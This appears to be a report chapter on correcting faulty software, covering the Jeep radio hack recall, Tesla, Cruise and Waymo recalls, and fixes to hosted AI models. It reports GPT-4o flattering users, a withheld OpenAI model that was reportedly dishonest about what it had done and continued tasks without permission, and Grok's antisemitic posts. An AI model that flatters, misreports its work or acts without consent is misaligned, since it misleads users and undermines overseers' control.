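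The mobile network operator, Sprint, could act faster than the supplier or the carmaker. It blocked access to the open port from its own network, without any action by owners. The recall report dates the block to 22 July, but the more detailed chronology says that Sprint tested it in one market that day and extended it nationwide on 23 July. The block removed the known long-range risk but left the faulty software in the radios. An attacker within about 30 metres could still have reached some cars through a short-range wireless connection. According to NHTSA's closing summary, reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, the short-range vulnerabilities were blocked on 27 July.

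Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with the new software, which they could install themselves or have a dealer install for free. Owners could also download the software. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,058,533 repaired vehicles in April 2016, about 75% of the total. By July 2017 the figure was 1,397,612, or nearly 99%. Many cars therefore waited a long time for the repair, though Sprint's block made the wait less dangerous.

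Fiat Chrysler also had to extend the recall in August 2015 to 7,810 Jeep Renegades with one of the affected radio models. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and reports about possible hacking and confirmed none. Of these, 26 came after a magazine had described the researchers' attack. The agency concluded that the measures by Sprint and Fiat Chrysler appeared to have worked.

During that review, NHTSA (2015) asked Fiat Chrysler how the radio checked that new software came from an authorised source and that programming tools were authorised. The questions mattered because a fix on a USB drive can be trusted only if the radio checks it properly.

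### Which other cars had Harman radios?

Harman, which made the radios in Fiat Chrysler's recalled cars, also supplied radios for other companies' cars, which the recall did not cover. NHTSA opened its review of the recall on 24 July 2015, and its *ODI Resume* (2015) stated that the agency would ask Harman whether it had supplied similar units for other vehicles. Five days later, the agency opened a separate investigation into Harman's equipment (Autoblog, 2015). *NHTSA Investigates HARMAN for hack attacks of FCA’s UConnect* (2015) estimated the number of units at 2.8 million.

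Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, called the hack "unique to Chrysler" (Clothier, 2015, *Jeep Flaw Not Reflected in Radios Supplied to Other Automakers, Harman Says*). Harman had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulator's investigation supported the claim. The agency looked at Harman systems in Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen cars and closed the case on 4 January 2016 without action. *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the agency found no reason to suspect that Harman's units for other carmakers had the same vulnerabilities.

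Whether a car with Harman equipment was vulnerable depended largely on how the carmaker had built that equipment into the car. *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* describes how Audi, for example, put its wireless services on a separate hardware module and placed a gateway between the car's communication networks. A list of Harman's customers would therefore have shown which cars to examine, but not which were vulnerable. Identifying the vulnerable cars required technical information from the supplier and the carmakers, which NHTSA had the legal power to demand.

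### Vehicles finished by a second manufacturer

Some vehicles are built by more than one company, which complicates the question of who counts as the manufacturer. One company may build a van with its engine, brakes and software, and another may turn it into an ambulance by adding a body, sirens and new control units. If the van maker later corrects the software that manages the battery, it may not know what the second company has connected to the battery. The second company knows what it added but cannot build or sign the van's original software.

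The UN working groups were still discussing these multistage vehicles in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper on them from CLCCR, an association of body and trailer builders, for a November 2025 workshop. The carmakers' association OICA submitted another, on managing the vehicles' software updates, to a March 2026 workshop.

Draft guidance on cybersecurity approval from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would require a new approval for a converted vehicle unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original remains valid. The manufacturer would have to describe the added components, their functions and their connections to the original vehicle, and argue that the added risk is negligible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a related proposal would leave the original approval valid if the added equipment is standard, only draws power from the vehicle and does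 not increase the cybersecurity risk. A refrigerator for medicines might qualify, but a device that reads data from the vehicle's internal network probably would not.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party GRVA adopted the scope proposal and an amended version of the guidance in September 2026 and sent both to the World Forum for its March 2027 session. The two documents, which concern Regulation 155, help the ambulance builder decide whether it needs its own cybersecurity approval. They don't specify who must test a later update of the van's software on the finished ambulance or who must deliver it, so for now the two manufacturers have to settle that in their contract.

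## Who can force a repair of driving software, and do remote repairs work?

A contract determines who repairs a vehicle's software only if the companies agree that it needs repair. If the manufacturer denies that a fault is dangerous, someone else needs the power to require a repair. In the United States, federal and state authorities have some of this power over automated cars. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can require a manufacturer to declare a defect and remedy it, and a state that issues permits for driverless cars can take them off its roads.

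### The duty to report a defect

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does much of its work after the cars are on sale. Under federal law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the defect free of charge. It must file a report, called a Part 573 report after the federal regulation that governs it, within five working days of that decision.

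The manufacturer states in the report how many vehicles may have the defect and what share probably do. It describes the defect, the danger and the remedy, and explains how the new part or software differs from the old. It also gives a chronology of how it found the problem and a schedule for telling owners and dealers. The form has boxes for advising owners not to drive the car or to park it outside. It has no field for evidence that the remedy works, though NHTSA can demand test results separately. NHTSA publishes the reports, so anyone can check when a company knew of a fault and what it did next.

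The five days run from the manufacturer's decision, which may come long after the first sign of trouble. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, decided on Friday 24 April 2026 to recall its cars over a fault on flooded roads. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report to 1 May, five working days later. Fiat Chrysler filed its Jeep recall 18 months after an outside test revealed the weakness. A manufacturer can gain time by delaying its decision, although a court may later find that it should have decided sooner.

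### What makes a recall "voluntary"

Almost all recalls are voluntary, meaning the manufacturer files before NHTSA orders it to. Once it has filed, its duties to notify, remedy and report are binding. Manufacturers often file after pressure from the regulator. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), for example, records that Tesla filed a software recall in December 2023 "after discussions with NHTSA", which had been investigating the cars' driver-assistance system.

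If a manufacturer refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA can make an initial decision that they have a safety defect. It must publish this decision and its evidence, and give the manufacturer and the public a chance to respond. It can then make a final decision and order a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to go to court to enforce the order. This can take years, so the power to order a recall matters mostly as a threat.

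NHTSA can obtain information much faster. In December 2025 it sent Waymo a list of questions about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the software version and video for each incident, and for all related tests. It also asked whether Waymo had taken any car off the road and what it had done before returning the car to service. Waymo also had to describe relevant software changes it might make in the next 120 days. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

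A recall does not in itself take cars off the road. Owners may go on driving, with the defect, until the remedy arrives.

### Progress reports and recall queries

After a recall begins, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. These cover how many vehicles were recalled, how many have been remedied, how many owners could not be reached, and how many vehicles are no longer available to repair. In a software recall, a vehicle counts as remedied once it has received the update, even if the fault remains.

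NHTSA examines this possibility through a recall query, an investigation into a recall that has already taken place. The agency may open one if it suspects that the remedy was inadequate or that the recall covered too few vehicles. Its review of the 2015 Jeep recall ended without further action, but a query can also lead to a second recall. If NHTSA finds after a hearing that a manufacturer has not met its duty to remedy the defect, the agency can order specific further steps.

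### Tesla's Autosteer recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The recall concerned Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla accepted that its controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", meaning that drivers could stop paying attention. Its remedy was an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended drivers from the feature if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla did not withdraw any cars from use while the update went out.

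The update quickly reached most of the recalled cars. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,821,966 cars as remedied in the first reported quarter, nearly 90% of the total. The 2026 edition lists 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025.

In April 2024, however, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) gives two of the agency's reasons. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update. NHTSA had also tested cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new software in how driver warnings began.

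The test is stronger evidence than the crashes. Some of the two million cars would crash even if the update had made drivers more attentive, and a count of crashes without the distance driven cannot show whether the risk fell. The test compared the two versions directly and found that, in one important condition, the update had not changed when the warnings began.

The query also concerned the content of the remedy. F&I and Showroom reported that part of it required drivers to opt in, and that drivers could reverse it. Tesla had also released later updates that appeared related to NHTSA's concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. If a manufacturer keeps improving its software after a recall, the public record may no longer show which change was supposed to fix the defect. The query appears to have still been open in late 2026, more than two and a half years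 after it began.

Remote repairs sometimes work. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*. Excess voltage could damage components on the steering system's circuit board. Tesla addressed this with an over-the-air update, and owners' complaints then fell. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and is not a neutral source, but a known cause and falling complaints are better evidence that a repair worked than a count of installations.

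### Do more cars get a remote repair than a workshop repair?

Tesla has also carried out recalls that required physical work on the car. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026) covers cars with the wrong driver's air bag, and *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026) covers steering wheels that might come loose. The last row of the table covers the 2015 Jeep recall.

| Recall | How the repair reached the car | Cars | Repaired after about two years |
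|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer | Over-the-air update | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Tesla air bag | Physical repair | 194 | 75.8% |
| Tesla steering wheel | Physical repair | 137 | 76.6% |
| Fiat Chrysler radio | USB drive or dealer | 1,416,903 | 98.6% |

The remote repair was also faster. After four quarterly reports, Tesla had updated 98.1% of the Autosteer cars but had replaced only 58.8% of the air bags. The difference is unsurprising, since an owner can accept an update at home but has to make time for a workshop visit.

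Still, the two physical recalls covered so few cars that a few slow owners could change the percentages noticeably. Workshop and mailed repairs can also catch up over time. Tesla had repaired all 137 steering wheels a year later, and Fiat Chrysler eventually reached almost the same percentage as Tesla with Autosteer. The main advantage of the remote update was that fewer people drove defective cars in the meantime.

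The reports are less informative about the cars Tesla did not update. There were 23,728 of them at the end of 2025, yet Tesla listed no owners as unreachable and no cars as removed, a category that covers scrapped, stolen and exported vehicles. The recall covered two million cars, some built as early as 2012, and it is hard to believe that none had been scrapped or exported. The zero for removed cars probably reflects how Tesla kept its records.

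### Cruise: a permit suspension and a recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing automated cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. It can restrict or suspend these permits. Its 2023 decisions against Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, show how this power differs from a federal recall.

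On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country.

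Cruise filed its federal recall in November, after its driverless service had stopped. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles, and the remedy was an update to keep a car stationary after a collision of this kind.

The recall put the defect on the public record and required Cruise to fix it. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's streets and gave the state control over their return, because even cars with corrected software needed a permit to run there. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

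### What Waymo can do as owner of the whole fleet

Waymo owns its taxis, develops their driving software and controls the connection over which it updates them, so it doesn't need to persuade owners to install anything or wait for a supplier to deliver a program. It can carry out nearly all of the eight steps of a correction by itself.

Its recalls are therefore a good test of how far such control goes. Four of them give the following numbers.

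| Fault and recall number | Vehicles | First restriction on driving | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | None at school hours | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | In development when Waymo filed |
| Entering freeway work zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | April 2026, again on 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | 11 November 2026, by the DMV | In development in late November |

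*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet in the November recall at 4,488 vehicles, based on the new recall documents. Press reports sometimes give 3,871, which is the number from the June recall. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway operation, while the November one also covered the sixth generation.

### An update that caused cars to pass school buses

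American drivers must generally stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

An earlier software update caused the fault. Waymo explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The new predictions led the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car moved off. The features had not caused this problem before the update. Testing only the changed part would probably not have revealed the fault, because it arose from combining the new predictions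 with the existing features.

Updates have made other cars dangerous too. In October 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids, and some lost power while their owners were driving. Stellantis withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. That hazard was obvious within hours, but the fault in Waymo's cars appeared only when one of them met a school bus in a particular situation, so a faulty release could spread through the fleet before anyone noticed a pattern.

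NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as children got off, and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It had only one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it highly likely that others had already occurred. Waymo later identified an event on 22 September, found through its own monitoring, as the first known case.

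Waymo released the correction quickly. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After validation, which the report does not describe, Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 vehicles in stages from 5 to 17 November.

Waymo decided to declare a recall only on 2 December, after it had finished the updates. Its earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, also came after the fix and covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before a November 2024 release. Releasing a safety fix before filing the paperwork is sensible, since drivers and pedestrians shouldn't have to wait longer for protection. But outsiders then learn what the company considers a defect only after it has judged its own repair a success.

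### Austin's request for a stop at school hours

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and had asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or would stop driving at these times, and whether it had a software fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

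Waymo agreed to the recall but declined the requested stop. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district could not compel Waymo to stop because Texas law had barred local authorities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. NHTSA had sent Waymo a question by email, not an order.

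If Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers, removing them for several hours a day could put more dangerous drivers on the same streets. But this argument for Waymo's position depends on how the cars behave near school buses, which was the point in doubt. Axios reported that the district had counted five more incidents in November after the updates. Some of these may have involved cars without the fix, as Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Pausing until the rollout ended and then checking the district's own video would have settled part of this question with little disruption.

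The next incidents were harder to explain by the timing of the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, described one of them in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

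The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this incident, because the human assistant advising the car made the mistake. Preventing a repeat would require changing the assistant's training or screen, or requiring the car to stay stopped when it detects a stop arm itself. The legal duty to correct a defect in a driving system is therefore of limited use if the company looks for the cause only in the car's software.

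### The query into the school-bus remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents known to the agency occurred after the date on which Waymo said it had updated every affected car. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

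This does not yet prove that the update failed. Waymo completed the fix about nine weeks after the faulty release came into wide use, and nearly a year before the query. If the fix had made no difference, more than four-fifths of the incidents should have happened after it, even if the summer holidays are left out, and a growing fleet would raise that share. NHTSA says only "a majority", which is also consistent with a fix that prevented many incidents but not all.

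Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, adds that Waymo reported no citations since March. That is encouraging, but an illegal pass leads to a citation only if somebody records it and a police force or school district acts on it. A better measure would be illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, before and after 17 November 2025. NHTSA may be able to calculate this, because in December 2025 it asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus.

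Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could check Waymo's repair without access to Waymo's software or data. In a city whose buses had no cameras, the same behaviour might have continued with far less evidence of it.

### Flooded roads: a recall before the remedy

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. The same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

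This made the cars less likely to meet a flood but did not correct the fault, so a car that met one might still drive in. Waymo declared the recall while it was developing the final remedy, and NHTSA's letter of 11 May required Waymo to amend its report with a description of that remedy.

Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within hours because nobody else had a right to drive the cars. Fiat Chrysler could not have done this with its Jeeps, because it had sold them. Waymo could have granted Austin's narrower request in November 2025 in the same way, so it chose to refuse.

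### Freeway work zones

Waymo's freeway recall also began with temporary restrictions. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its service better aware of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. They either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

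Waymo's safety board first discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The first published version of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) promised software improvements but gave no completion date. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), said the remedy was still under development and that Waymo was restricting freeway driving in the meantime.

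Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so remote staff could do more to help such a car. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June, according to the amended report of 2 July. Perhaps only updated cars returned to the freeway before the 29th, but the report does not specify this.

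Federal law did not require Waymo to get NHTSA's approval before resuming. The company had imposed the restriction itself, tested its own fix and decided when the fix was good enough.

### California restricts freeway driving

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the recall filing that the company changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, apparently to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

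On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot test a correction on these freeways without a person in the driver's seat.

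California's freeway ban was narrower than the suspension of Cruise, because Waymo's taxis could continue on ordinary streets, and it applied only within the state. Waymo had offered freeway rides in two Californian areas and in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 17 November, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* that the company had paused them all. The pause outside California was Waymo's own decision (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

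Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed the update for this fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

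In the case of the closed lanes, the state acted before the federal recall. NHTSA would have had to establish a defect before it could order a remedy, whereas the DMV needed only to find that the permitted operation was too dangerous to continue. The DMV cannot write the correction or compel Waymo to finish it, but it can keep Waymo off the freeways until the correction is finished, which is a strong incentive for a company that wants to offer freeway rides.

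The DMV has also taken over the decision on the return to service in California, and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. The record since June suggests that a few weeks without incidents should not be enough. The incidents that Waymo listed in its November recall began on 1 October, more than three months after its cars had started to return to the freeways. Deliberately sending cars towards many different lane closures, with a safety driver on board, would provide better evidence than waiting to see whether the next closure causes trouble.

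## Who can change a model that runs on its developer's servers?

A company that hosts its own AI model has much the same control over it as Waymo has over its taxis. It can change the service for every customer at once, normally without needing a public authority's approval first. The company can change the model's behaviour in several places, and some changes take minutes while others take months.

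### The layers of a hosted model

| Layer | Who typically changes it | How long it takes | What a customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and rate limits | Security or operations staff | Minutes | Refused or delayed requests |
| Routing to another model | Infrastructure engineers | Minutes to hours | Different answers, sometimes without notice |
| System prompt | Product engineers | Minutes to hours, plus testing | A change in tone or habits |
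| Safety classifiers | Safety staff | Hours to adjust, days or weeks to retrain | More or fewer blocked requests |
| Serving software | Infrastructure engineers | Hours to weeks | Usually nothing, unless there is a bug |
| Fine-tuning | Training researchers, with approval for release | Weeks | A new version of the model |
| Retraining | Training researchers and company leaders | Months | A new model |

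These times are approximate, and companies divide the work differently. In the insurer's case, where the claims assistant rejects photographed receipts, the fastest layers would help least. The provider could limit how many requests the assistant sends, which would only reduce the number of wrong rejections. A safety classifier could block some of the rejections, but the claims would still be unpaid.

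Routing determines which model or group of servers receives a request. If an earlier model read receipts correctly and is still running, the provider could roll back by sending the insurer's requests to it.

The system prompt is quick to edit, but the provider doesn't always write it. The provider writes the prompt for a chat product such as ChatGPT, but companies that build their own products with the model write their own, as the software firm does for the claims assistant. These companies usually connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

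Serving software runs a model's weights on the provider's chips and turns the results into text. A bug in this software can make answers worse while the weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, whereas retraining starts over and produces new weights. Either might fix the receipt fault or only hide it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded.

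Staff watched user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. By then, the faulty version had been in full use for about three days.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had already felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial. OpenAI decided to release it and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

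The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way.

OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block future launches, even when the evidence was partly based on judgement.

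The company appears to have acted on that promise in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission. Holding back a model before release is much easier than correcting it afterwards, because no customer depends on it yet.

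### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt by someone who had bypassed the company's review process. It announced on 15 May that it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). US lawmakers date the modification to 14 May in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), so the correction took about a day.

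xAI promised new checks to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review. Less than two months later, another change put the wrong instructions into Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to related code brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Grok went on to post antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler.

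Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to Grok was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI removed an instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It published an explanation on 12 July. It also removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.

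In May, xAI identified an unauthorized change to Grok. In July, it traced the fault to an update but did not make clear who had reviewed that update. In their letter, the lawmakers asked which tests Grok updates had to pass and whether the May update had followed a different process.

Removing a bad instruction only returns a model to its earlier behaviour. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt. Maginative quotes him as saying there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, xAI had to change the model itself, which takes much longer.

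### Claude's serving faults

The three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's serving software, so neither the model's weights nor its prompt needed repair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often.

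On 5 August, the routing bug began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first under 1%, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August, meant to spread work evenly across the servers, increased that share. It peaked at 16% on 31 August, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September. On 12 September, after reporting two of the bugs resolved, Anthropic found that one of them had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

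### Two cases from 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Anthropic's models had got worse, this time mainly in the programming assistant Claude Code. The limit on wordiness was one cause, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two others.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model thought by default, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Users could reverse the change in their settings, but most kept the default. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

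The other cause was a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm its cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

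Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release riskier changes gradually. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. The three faults did not affect the API, so companies that used Claude models in their own products with their own prompts avoided them.

Anthropic handled a more obvious fault much faster. At 14:33 on 10 January 2026, it began investigating error messages from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accepts very long inputs. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) records a diagnosis at 15:00 and a fix at 15:16. The company declared the incident over at 15:41.

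| Case | Fault went live | First signal | Diagnosis | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | Behaviour by 27 April, likely cause by 2 May | Prompt change on 27 April, rollback from 28 April |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025 | Grok's public replies | By 15 May | By 15 May |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | Grok's public replies | Explanation on 12 July | Bot disabled after 16 hours, then instructions removed |
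| Claude routing | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | By 4 September | From 4 September |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users' complaints | After more than a week | 10 April |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 errors | 10 January 2026 | By 14:33 | 15:00 | 15:16 |

The delays were mostly in noticing and diagnosing the faults. Monitoring software can count error messages, but a slightly worse answer produces no error message. Grok's posts were public and plainly offensive, so xAI had little to investigate before it could act.

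The dates come mainly from the companies, which decide what counts as the first signal. Customers can learn from these accounts how long a correction took, but seldom who had to approve it. OpenAI described the launch of the flattering GPT-4o as a company decision and did not name a responsible person or committee. Anthropic described its reviews and tests but not who approved the release.

### What a customer can do without the provider

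The insurer can stop its assistant, and the software firm can rewrite the prompt, add a filter for rejections that mention missing receipts, or move to another supplier, but none of these measures repairs the model itself.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a separate copy of a model. The software firm could then train its copy on photographed receipts, but the provider would still run that copy on its servers and could withdraw it.

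A firm that changes supplier has to redirect the assistant's requests and test the whole assistant again, because another model may read receipts well but misread policy exclusions. Bouzoukas, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommends an exit plan with a simple fallback for when the supplier is unavailable. He also wants customers to be able to reproduce failures without relying only on the supplier's explanations.

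His test is whether a company can establish, within one business day of a significant supplier change or incident, what changed, who was affected and which controls worked. The insurer could probably identify the affected claims that quickly if it kept good records, but it could rarely find out what had changed inside the model without help. Anthropic itself needed about a month to trace the routing bug. A shorter deadline for the supplier to share what it knows would be more realistic than expecting a full diagnosis in a day.

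### Pinning a version

A customer can often pin a model, which means choosing a fixed version instead of a name that always refers to the latest one. OpenAI, for example, has offered API customers versions with a date in their names. If the software firm pins a version, it can test the next one before the insurer's customers encounter it. Ordinary ChatGPT users could not pin a version when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

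Pinning a model version protects customers mainly against changes to the weights. The provider can still change the serving software, access limits and safety classifiers. An Anthropic customer who requested the same version of Sonnet 4 throughout August 2025 could still have received worse answers because of a routing bug outside the model.

Pinning can also prolong a fault. Suppose the provider releases a version on 1 June that reads photographed receipts correctly. The software firm has pinned the old version and needs six weeks to test the new one, so the assistant keeps rejecting valid claims until mid-July. A customer with automatic updates gets the correction on 1 June, along with any new faults in the same release. The software firm could shorten the delay by keeping a set of test claims ready, and could send all doubtful claims to staff until testing is finished.

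The provider eventually retires old versions, since keeping them available takes up computing capacity. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If the software firm got 60 days' notice but needed 80 days to test a replacement, it would have to release the new version before finishing its tests or leave the insurer without an assistant for 20 days. The firm also can't roll back to a version once it has been retired.

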